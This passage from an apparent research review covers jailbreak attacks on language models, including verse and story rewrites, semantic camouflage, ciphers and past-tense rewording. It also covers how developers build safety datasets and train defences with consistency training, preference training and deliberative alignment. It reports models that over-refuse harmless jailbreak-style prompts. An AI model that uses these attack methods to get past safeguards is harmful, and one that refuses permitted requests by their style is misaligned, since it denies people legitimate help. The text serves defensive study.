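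The researchers also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They condensed the attention patterns for the first 50 tokens of each response into 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on them. One probe told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the response would be unsafe reached only 67% within prose and 66% within verse, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes poetic form well, and that this has little connection with how it detects harm.

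The high accuracy on verse is unsurprising. Verse has line breaks, and these poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so almost any measurement would separate the two. The low accuracy on safety shows that attention, summarised this coarsely, carries only a weak signal of it. The researchers acknowledge that the decision to refuse may well happen in other parts of the network.

Length is also a confound for the jump from 10% to 47%, and prose padded to the same length would have been a useful control. Another confound is that the rewriting model was instructed to make each poem a request for practical guidance, which the prose original may not have been. Some of the increase could therefore come from the changed request rather than the change in style. Bisconti and colleagues used the same benchmark and rewriting model, so their 43% may have the same problem, although they say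 their instruction forbade enriching the harmful content.

One small result doesn't fit the rest. Sorokoletova and colleagues also hand-labelled the responses to a separate set of 20 pairs, and Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to overturn a result from 1,200, but the set matches the original 20 hand-written poems in number and in its four subject areas. If these are the same poems, the set provides the missing prose baseline for one model, and verse made almost no difference.

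### Tales and plain rewrites

After studying poems, Icaro Lab tested stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk tales and asked 26 models to analyse them with the categories Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. They report an average ASR of 71.3%, but it is unclear whether this covers all 40 tales, as in one table, or only the ten most successful, as in others.

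Besides changing the style, the tales add a fictional setting and a respectable academic task, and the researchers think that competing objectives contribute alongside mismatched generalization. The tales also already contained harmful material, so a model that only restated it could count as unsafe. Still, some models that had resisted the hand-written poems did much worse on the tales. GPT-5 nano went from 0% to 38% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 10% to 33%. The underlying requests differed, but a low score on poems evidently doesn't prove that a model resists literary prompts in general.

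Plain rewrites can also work, and sometimes changing a request to the past tense is enough. *SemanticCamo* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automated a more elaborate kind of rewrite, which replaces the dangerous part of a request with a description of its properties, much as someone might ask about "a risen staple food made from flour" instead of bread. On 520 harmful requests, its ASR averaged 80% across six models, all now superseded, and ranged from 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. CipherChat, the cipher attack from 2023, averaged 6% in the same tests.

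A filter that blocks high-perplexity text stopped none of these prompts. The model must infer what the description refers to, but most of the models Yan and colleagues checked did so more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 was worse at this, and the attack succeeded less often on it than on four of the other five models. Like the tales, the method also wraps the request in a harmless-looking task, so its 80% success rate isn't due to rewording alone.

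Some defences have another model paraphrase each incoming prompt. This can stop an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but a faithful paraphrase preserves an attack that depends on meaning. Yan and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered the ASR of their attack by 11 to 19 percentage points but left it above 50% on every model. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a defence that took a vote over several paraphrases raised the ASR of semantic attacks from 13.3% to 16.0% over 1,200 conversations, perhaps because some paraphrases used wording that safety training had missed.

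### Does the rewrite still ask for the same thing?

Suppose a rewrite turns "How do I bake bread?" into "Why do people love the smell of a bakery?" The subjects are similar, but a good answer to the second question contains no recipe. If a rewrite softened a harmful request in the same way, a model that answered it would have done nothing wrong, but a judge that only checks for refusals would still count the answer as a successful attack.

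This shift in meaning, or semantic drift, can inflate an ASR considerably. Let $r$ be the share of rewrites that keep the original request, $c$ the share of those that the model answers, and $b$ the share of the softened rewrites that it answers. The share of prompts that the model does not refuse is then

$$N = rc + (1-r)\,b$$

but only $rc$ counts as a failure. With invented values of $r$ = 0.8, $c$ = 0.25 and $b$ = 0.95, the model answers 39% of the prompts and fails on 20%.

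Real measurements can differ even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests. One attack had the target model reword the request repeatedly. On Qwen3-8B, its ASR was 100% by a keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 4% when a judge model compared the response with the original request and rated how specific and convincing the response was. Drift is only one possible reason for the gap, since a model can also give an empty answer to a faithful rewrite. No one has validated that judge against human labels in this setting, either. On Vicuna, an older model, the attack's ASR was 64% by the same judge, so rewording sometimes does get real help.

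The poetry studies used stricter judges than a keyword check, but their rubric was broad. Bisconti and colleagues counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, even if the response contained no usable instructions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a person or program that scores a response against the original request, not the transformed one. They point out that even such a judge can make comparisons misleading if its errors differ between types of attack. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

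$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both prose and verse, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other responses to prose and 20% of those to verse, the reported rates are about 11% and 27%, although verse made no difference at all. The human labels in the poetry studies make an error of that size unlikely. They are less of a safeguard against drift, because a person who checks whether a response is harmful need not ask whether the poem still made the original request.

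Some test prompts are harmless even before anyone rewrites them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political questions from one benchmark. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Bisconti and colleagues screened their converted poems and discarded those whose hazard category had changed, which were fewer than 1%. This test is coarse: a poem about the history of ovens would pass a check for "baking", though it no longer asks for a recipe. Yan and colleagues controlled meaning more closely, because an attack also fails if the request becomes too vague to answer. Their system rated each replacement as too vague, suitable or too dangerous, and revised the unsuitable ones. This raised the ASR from 75% to 84%, which suggests that the first replacements were often too vague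 or too dangerous.

Rewording an attack prompt to avoid familiar phrasing can also weaken it. In an experiment in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a language model replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts until a defence no longer matched them to its store of known attacks. The reworded prompts succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the originals, possibly because the rewording had removed cues that made them work. Developers who generate rewrites for training face a similar trade-off, because rewrites that stay close to the original add little variety, while those that stray too far may no longer call for a refusal.

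## How are transformed prompts turned into a training set?

Developers start with ordinary requests, called seeds, because the right response is easier to decide before a request is disguised. They transform each seed, check that the result still asks for the same thing, and pair it with the response that suits the original. They also remove duplicates, add ordinary training data and hold out some transformations for testing. AI companies rarely publish their safety data, so the most detailed accounts describe academic datasets and guard models.

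### Seeds and their harmless twins

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes WildJailbreak, a large public dataset of this kind. GPT-4 wrote its seeds, which are 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories and 50,050 harmless requests that look risky because of their vocabulary or subject. One of the harmless requests asks how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi.

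Harmless seeds seem to work best when they are close in topic to the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless parts of harmful training prompts, which the model comes to associate with refusal. If several harmful prompts mention an oven, the model may start to refuse questions about ovens. The researchers extracted these parts and used them to generate 248 harmless prompts. On Llama 2, refusals of harmless requests were much lower with these prompts than with about 22,000 general instructions.

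### Transforming and checking

A program that produces flips and encodings should also undo each one and compare the result with the seed, because some rules lose information. Suppose a leetspeak program replaces "e" with 3, "s" with 5 and "o" with 0. Undoing it turns "bake at 350 degrees" into "bake at eso degrees", because the inserted digits are indistinguishable from the original ones.

A prompt that a program can decode may still be unreadable to the model. If the target response to such a prompt is, for example, a bread recipe, training rewards the model for guessing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains its guard model on common encodings and reversed text only to cover familiar disguises, not to teach it decoding in general.

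For verse and semantic rewrites, the developer has to tell a language model what kinds of rewriting to use. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of real users' chats. They gathered prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful responses from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 by hand and named 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to find more. This produced 105,438 uses of a tactic, which they grouped by meaning into 5,688 distinct tactics. The most common involve style, genre, formatting or an invented context, so they are closer to semantic rewrites than to ciphers.

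Language models then rewrote the seeds with randomly chosen tactics, two to seven at a time for the harmful ones. This produced 82,728 harmful prompts and 78,706 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. With the plain seeds, WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts, each paired with a response. (A developer who has seen just one example of a new attack can also have a language model generate many more like it.)

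Rewritten prompts need to be checked for changes in meaning. Jiang and colleagues used one classifier to discard rewrites that had gone off topic and another to discard those that were no longer risky requests. In a test of the attacks on an older model, the two filters together cut the average number of attempts per success from 3.64 to 2.46. *INSEP* (2026) also uses two judges, one to check that a reworded prompt is equivalent to the original and the other to check that it is still unsafe. Its pool of harmful prompts grew from 1,627 to 5,056. The researchers made three paraphrases of every prompt, which alone would have added 4,881, and also translated every prompt into another language and back, so a large share of the candidates must have been discarded.

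When Anthropic's researchers built attack prompts for testing, they filtered them by comparing answers instead of prompts. They gave the plain request and its transformed version to a model trained to be helpful without regard to harm, and discarded the transformed prompt if the two answers had too little in common. This checks both that the transformed prompt keeps the original intent and that it can be decoded, since a model that can't read a prompt won't give the right answer. But the check depends on one model's abilities, so it would discard a cipher that this model can't read even if a later model could.

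Some transformations fail even after repeated attempts. For *BELLS-O* (2026), a set of tests for guard models, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia applied nine kinds of transformation to each of 720 seed prompts, which should have produced 6,480 prompts. They got 6,406, because 74 of the translations into less common languages, about a tenth, still failed the quality check after five attempts.

### Choosing the response

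Training a guard model requires only a label for each prompt, but training a chatbot requires a written answer. The simplest answer to a harmful prompt is a short refusal. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew each refusal at random from 20 wordings so that the model would not overfit to one phrase.

A safe partial answer declines the harmful part and helps with any legitimate need behind the request. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write such answers from a template. Each answer names the harmful element, refers to the relevant law or ethical principle, and offers constructive suggestions in a considerate tone. The result can be clumsy. One published example calls the request "illegal and immoral" and then compliments the user's enthusiasm for technology. Partial answers also need more checking than refusals, because any helpful sentence could reveal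 something harmful.

For disguised harmful prompts, Jiang and colleagues reused the refusals that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain seed prompts. This applies the principle of invariance directly, and the model writing the responses never has to interpret a disguised prompt. The method works only if the disguised prompt still makes the same request as the seed.

The harmless twin should be paired with a normal, helpful answer, which can come from the model itself. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers took harmless jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled four answers to each and kept one that was not a refusal. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded a usable answer. If the refusals had been spread evenly over the prompts, only 0.1% of prompts would have received four refusals ($0.175^4 \approx 0.001$),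 rather than 9%. The model must therefore have refused some prompts almost every time. This method drops those prompts, although the model needs correct examples for them most. Another model or a person could write the missing answers.

For encoded prompts, the developer also has to decide whether to encode the replies. Plain-text replies seem safer, because GPT-4 gave far more harmful answers when both the request and the reply were in Base64 than when only one of them was.

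### What a model learns if only harmful prompts are transformed

A guard model that meets only harmful reversed prompts in training can simply learn to block all reversed text. Adding an equal number of harmless reversed prompts removes this shortcut. If the guard ignores the content and blocks reversed text with probability $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

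The lowest possible value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. To get below it, the guard has to use the content of the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies this principle to all its transformations, so that a disguise by itself carries no information about the label. Its training data include 155,769 harmless twins. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* makes a similar point about testing, that only encoded harmless prompts can reveal that a model refuses all encoded text.

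Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples together with different parts of WildJailbreak:

| Safety data added | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, harmful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
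| Jailbreak-style only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Leaving out the harmless data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks by 1.5 percentage points, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style as the jailbreaks. On a separate test of plain harmless requests, the model refused only 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all the data. It had evidently learned to refuse the style of a jailbreak. A developer who tested over-refusal only on plain text would have missed the problem.

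The table also shows that training on plain requests did little to protect against jailbreaks, and that training on jailbreaks alone left the model partly vulnerable to plain requests. The 1.7% was measured on new prompts from the same generator that produced the training data. On human-written jailbreak templates from another source, the model trained on all four types had an ASR of 14%, down from 66% without safety data. These results are for a small model from 2023, though later work still uses the dataset.

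Besides relying on form, a classifier might take the shortcut of learning to tell two language models apart if one writes all the harmful poems and the other writes all the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues worried about a related problem in their tests. To remove traces of the generator, they had a different model paraphrase the machine-written samples for content moderation, both the harmful requests and all the responses. In a training set, it would be simpler to have the same model write both halves of each pair.

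### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful seed prompts and 1,000 harmless ones on matching topics, and sets aside 200 of each for testing. The training set contains flipped, encoded and reworded versions of the remaining prompts, while poetic versions appear only in the test set.

| | Seeds | Forms | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 harmful, 800 harmless | Plain, flip, encoding, rewrite | 1,600 × 4 = 6,400 |
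| Test | 200 harmful, 200 harmless | Plain, flip, encoding, rewrite, verse | 400 × 5 = 2,000 |

In every form, half of the training rows call for a refusal or a safe partial answer, and half call for normal help. In the test set, 400 rows are plain, 1,200 put new requests into trained families, and 400 belong to a family that the model has never trained on. To also test new variants within a family, the developer could use the Caesar cipher and Base64 as the training encodings and include some Morse code in the test set.

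The developer has to split the seeds into training and test sets before transforming them. Suppose a program instead made all four trained forms of every seed and then put a random fifth of the rows into the test set. The chance that a test row's three other forms also landed in the test set would be about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so nearly every test row would have another form of the same seed in the training data.

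Duplicates should also be removed before the transformation. Wu and colleagues remove prompts that share too many word sequences with earlier ones, but this method would not match "bake bread" with its Base64 version. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) removes duplicates among the seeds, uses a language model to rewrite each remaining seed three times in each of seven styles, and then removes duplicates among the rewrites. If a transformed prompt fails a check, it is sensible to drop its twin as well. Harmful rewrites probably fail more often than harmless ones, so dropping only the failures would leave a surplus of harmless prompts in that form.

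Holding out whole families of attacks leaves much less training data. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applied 12 attacks to 808 requests to produce 9,696 prompts. It reserved half for testing and trained on only five of the attacks, which left 2,020 prompts for training, about a fifth of the total. A small test set also makes results less precise. With 200 harmful poems, a measured attack success rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is enough to tell 10% from 40% but not from 13%.

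Finally, the developer mixes in ordinary examples so that the model keeps its general abilities. Jiang and colleagues used three ordinary examples for every two from WildJailbreak, which here would mean adding 9,600. They first removed refusals from the ordinary data, because some responses began by refusing and then complied. Published proportions vary widely. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* uses two harmless prompts for each harmful one, while altered and synthetic attack rows make up 11.3% of the training data in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026). Jiang and colleagues found that even 2,000 safety examples helped a good deal, but they needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary ones, to get more than 95% satisfactory responses. The 6,400 rows in this example would probably be only a useful start.

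### Three kinds of variety

The 6,400 rows contain only 1,600 different requests, so a developer has to choose between adding seeds and adding transformations. Wu and colleagues separately tested lexical diversity (varied wording), intent diversity (varied kinds of harm) and tactic diversity (varied jailbreak methods).

To get varied wording and intents, they had a language model invent scenarios in 14 areas of harm, derive characters from them, and write requests in each character's voice. This gave 26,311 examples. For a second set of 18,773, they applied six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, rare languages and the past tense. They replaced a plain request with its transformed version only if that version jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B, so the selection favours transformed prompts that work on one small model.

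In the wording test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 3,000 examples. The attack success rate, averaged over seven benchmarks, was 27% before this training and 12% after training on varied wording. It was 19% after training on examples with simplified vocabulary or on requests chosen to resemble one another.

To test the effect of varying intents, they compared training on two areas of harm with training on all 14. The narrower model did slightly better in its own two areas and worse in the others. To test the effect of varying tactics, they measured the average attack success rate (ASR) over a partly different set of benchmarks. It was 37% before training, 24% after training on past-tense prompts alone, 20% after training on one method that combines several rewriting steps, and 10% after training on the full mixture.

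In the tactics test, training on past-tense requests cut the ASR on a past-tense benchmark from 41% to 12%, but the ASR on a benchmark that used role-play characters rose from 44% to 49%. Both tactics are semantic rewrites, so training on one tactic in a family evidently doesn't always help with another. Training on the mixture cut the role-play ASR to 9%, but the mixture included role-play, so this isn't evidence of transfer.

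All three kinds of variety helped, but they can't be ranked because the experiments used different baselines and benchmarks. The results also don't rule out the shortcut described above, because the training and safety benchmark prompts were all harmful. Wu and colleagues report that general helpfulness improved, but that doesn't show how the model treats a harmless request in a cipher.

### Constitutional Classifiers

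Anthropic has published the fullest account of a company using this kind of data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to block information about chemical weapons. They built these classifiers separately from the chatbot because, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a chatbot on successful attacks had not generalized reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

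The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as the chemistry of cooking and baking. A model that had not been trained to avoid harm wrote prompts and responses on these topics, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then varied the text by translating it, paraphrasing it, rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these steps. They withheld some details for security. Using more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust at the same rate of false alarms.

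The data generated from the harmless list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid over-refusal. Without that data, robustness was more than 40% lower, even though the classifiers still trained on a general pool of harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that is worse at separating harmful from harmless text raises more false alarms, so its developers have to set a more lenient threshold, which lets more attacks through.

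According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4% on about 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, but it refused about 44% of real traffic.

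Sharma and colleagues also set aside 5,681 attack prompts whose techniques and transformations were absent from the training data. Surprisingly, the classifier that checks responses did better on these than on attacks of the kinds used in training. They note that the new transformations applied to the prompts, so the responses were not necessarily unlike those in the training data. These attacks also tended to degrade Claude's answers, which may have made the answers easier to flag. Holding out a transformation of the prompt is therefore a weak test of a classifier that reads only the response.

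Anthropic made an exception to the principle of harmless twins for ciphers. Its classifiers flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. They don't have to decode anything to apply this rule, but they also flag people who have harmless reasons to use a cipher. The rule did not stop every cipher attack. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants seriously tried to break the system, and one found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Ciphers and encodings were among the most successful strategies, along with role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

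The 2026 successor used the same method to produce its training data. Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with one that reads each response together with its prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The final version, which adds a lightweight check of the model's internal activity, had one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

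The rates are uncertain because so few weaknesses were found. The true rate behind the one in 198,000 could be higher than the older design's measured rate, so the evidence for better robustness is encouraging but not conclusive. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took much effort and automated tools. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% seems to come from changes other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

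## Which training methods make use of transformed prompts?

A plain request $x$, such as "How do I bake bread?", can be paired with its reversed form $\tilde{x}$, "?daerb ekab I od woH". A developer with many such pairs, some harmless and some harmful, can train a model on them in several ways, which differ in where the right response to $\tilde{x}$ comes from and in whether the loss compares words, preferences or the model's internal states.

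### Refusals and preferences

In supervised training, the developer supplies a response $y$ to the transformed prompt and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The developer uses the plain request $x$ only to help choose $y$, so it doesn't appear in the loss.

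Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe two ways a stored set of responses can go stale. The developer's rules may change, so the old data trains the model to follow an outdated policy. The responses may also come from an older, weaker model, and training on them may make the new model worse. Their evidence for the second problem is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks after training on its predecessor's responses than after training on its own. But across their jailbreak experiments, training on responses from older models consistently led to lower scores on the MMLU exam.

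Training a model to imitate a stronger model's refusals can also make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, when they trained three open models to imitate how OpenAI's o1-mini refused jailbreaks in many languages.

Refusal training may also affect little more than the first few tokens of a response. If an attack gets the model past those tokens, the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow. One remedy leaves the prompts unchanged and inserts refusals at random depths in harmful answers, so that the model learns to stop partway. This could help with encoded prompts, because a model may begin to answer before it has decoded the request.

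In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid\tilde{x})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}\right]\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the preference, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Irpan and colleagues took both responses from the model itself, using its refusal of the plain request as the preferred response and its harmful answer to the jailbroken version as the rejected one.

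In their tests, DPO often lowered the attack success rate (ASR) at least as much as consistency training did, but the trained models also refused more harmless requests. One possible reason is that harmful and helpful answers share much of their wording, such as "Here are the steps", so training a model against harmful answers may also make it less likely to give helpful ones.

### Consistency training

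Consistency training teaches a model to respond to $\tilde{x}$ as it already responds to $x$. The simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), began as a way to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. The developer records the model's answer to the plain request, then trains the model to give that answer to the transformed request. The loss is the same as in supervised training, but $y$ comes from the model itself. If the developer's rules change, the updated model can generate new answers.

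Irpan and colleagues built their pairs from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They wrapped each request in role-play, added text before or after it, or hid it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

They also tried matching the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally at each layer as it reads a prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

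$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ for the weights before training. An experiment on multiple-choice questions had suggested that this might work. When the researchers copied the activations from a plain question into the model's processing of a version in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

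Unlike BCT, ACT has to compare matching tokens, and Irpan and colleagues used the longest ending the two prompts share. This suits a jailbreak that puts a story in front of an intact request. But the bread question and its reversed form end in different characters, so the only tokens they share at the end are the special markers that close every prompt. A cipher or a poem has the same problem. ACT might still have some effect at those last positions, but it seems a poor fit for transformations that replace the whole text.

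These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, averaged over two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones:

| Training | ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the harmful sets, BCT lowered the ASR from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also substantially increased refusals of harmless prompts. The 75.5% figure comes from only 191 harmless prompts, so its confidence interval runs from about 67% to 84%. Those prompts were all chosen because they look harmful, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

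This drawback may come largely from the data rather than the method. Every training pair was harmful, because the researchers wanted to compare the methods without other ingredients. The experiments with WildJailbreak showed that training on harmful jailbreaks alone teaches a model to refuse prompts based on their style. Harmless pairs are easy to add in consistency training, since the model's own answer to the plain bread question is the target for the reversed one.

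The method trains the model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one, so a model that answers a harmful request in plain English would learn to answer the disguised version too. The researchers therefore discarded pairs in which the plain version got an unsafe response. They also tested on a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks but didn't report the results separately, so the 2.9% doesn't measure how much of the robustness transfers to new jailbreaks.

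### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT records an answer once and repeats it during training. The method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, or OPCT, has the model write a new response to the transformed prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain request and calculates how probable each token of that response would have been. The loss for each token is

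$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the model starts its reply to a reversed harmful request with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher, reading the request in plain English, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01. Then $\delta = \ln(0.8/0.01) \approx 4.4$, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model happens to start with "Sorry", at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, then $\delta \approx -2.2$, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. For the reversed bread question the teacher would have no objection to "Sure".

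The researchers, at New York University, trained three open models on only 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a jailbroken version that another language model had written, often as a role-play or a film scene. They tested the models on 100 other requests. Before training, the attack success rate was 32% for Qwen3-4B, 38% for Qwen3-8B and 36% for gpt-oss-20b. OPCT lowered these rates to 0%, 0% and 1%, and BCT lowered them to 0%, 4% and 0%, so the two methods did about equally well on ready-made jailbreaks.

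BCT and OPCT differed more when the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. This attacker succeeded on about 97% of the test requests against the undefended models. Against BCT it succeeded on roughly 12% with Qwen3-4B and 4% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% against OPCT. The two methods were about equal on gpt-oss-20b. With 100 test requests, the gap on Qwen3-4B is probably real, but the one on Qwen3-8B could be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the average success rate of attacks against BCT. Its abstract implies 13%, its introduction gives 87%, and the results for each model imply about 5%.

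OPCT's clearest advantage was that it better preserved the models' abilities. Jailbreak training with BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction-following, and made it refuse far more harmless requests. OPCT left it much more capable, which the researchers attribute to training on the model's own current responses instead of a fixed set.

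The training settings may also have contributed. For gpt-oss-20b, BCT made nine passes over the same 100 prompts and stored answers, at ten times OPCT's learning rate. Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over about ten times as much data. BCT might have done less damage with fewer passes or a lower learning rate. The comparison also includes no preference training. OPCT is slower. Its three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT, though on partly different hardware.

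All the pairs in the OPCT study were rewordings, and the pairs that Irpan and colleagues describe leave the request readable. Either method could next be tried on ciphers or flips, but a model that can't decode a prompt has no good way to match the teacher's behavior on the plain version.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the safety rules and how to reason about them before answering, whereas the methods so far teach a model what to answer. OpenAI used this method on its o-series models, beginning with o1.

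Training starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI gives this model a prompt $x$ together with the relevant safety rules $s$, and the model writes a chain of reasoning $c$ and an answer $y$. A second model that knows the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on what is left:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x), \qquad (c,y)\sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, x)$$

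The model therefore has to recall the rules without seeing them. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model that can read the rules assigns the rewards. Like BCT, the method collects responses under conditions that bring out good behaviour and trains the model to give them under ordinary conditions. People don't have to write the reasoning or the answers.

The method doesn't require pairs of plain and transformed prompts, but it affects how a model handles a transformed one. The probability of a response is now a sum over possible chains of reasoning:

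$$P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \tilde{x})\,P(y \mid c, \tilde{x})$$

If the chain of thought contains the decoded request, the model can use the plain text when it chooses its answer. In OpenAI's main example, a user sent o1 a request in ROT13, with instructions to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message letter by letter, noted that the user seemed to be trying to trick it, and compared the request with the rules. It then refused.

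One transcript can't show whether o1 had to be trained on ciphers to do this. To find out, researchers would have to train one model with encoded and multilingual attacks and another without them, then compare the two on encoded prompts. OpenAI says in its announcement that the method generalizes strongly to situations unlike the training data, but it gives no figures for such a comparison. It does report that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

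Later work supports the general idea but shows some limits. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025) reports that plain refusal training generalizes poorly to new attacks and that training a model to reason with guidelines does significantly better. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 safer overall but still vulnerable to requests disguised as mathematics. A model that treats a disguised request as a mathematical problem may never restate it in plain words, leaving no plain request to check against the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model.

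The language of the reasoning may matter too. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* found that safety in other languages depended on translating the reasoning in the training data as well as the prompts. The post suggests, as an interpretation and not a proof, that a model tends to reason in the language of the prompt and so may have learned its safety reasoning only in English. By the same logic, a model that decodes a cipher and reasons in English should be safer than one that reasons in the cipher.

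### Changing the internal states

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, act on a model's internal states while it writes a response. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, give its two parts, which can be written as one loss:

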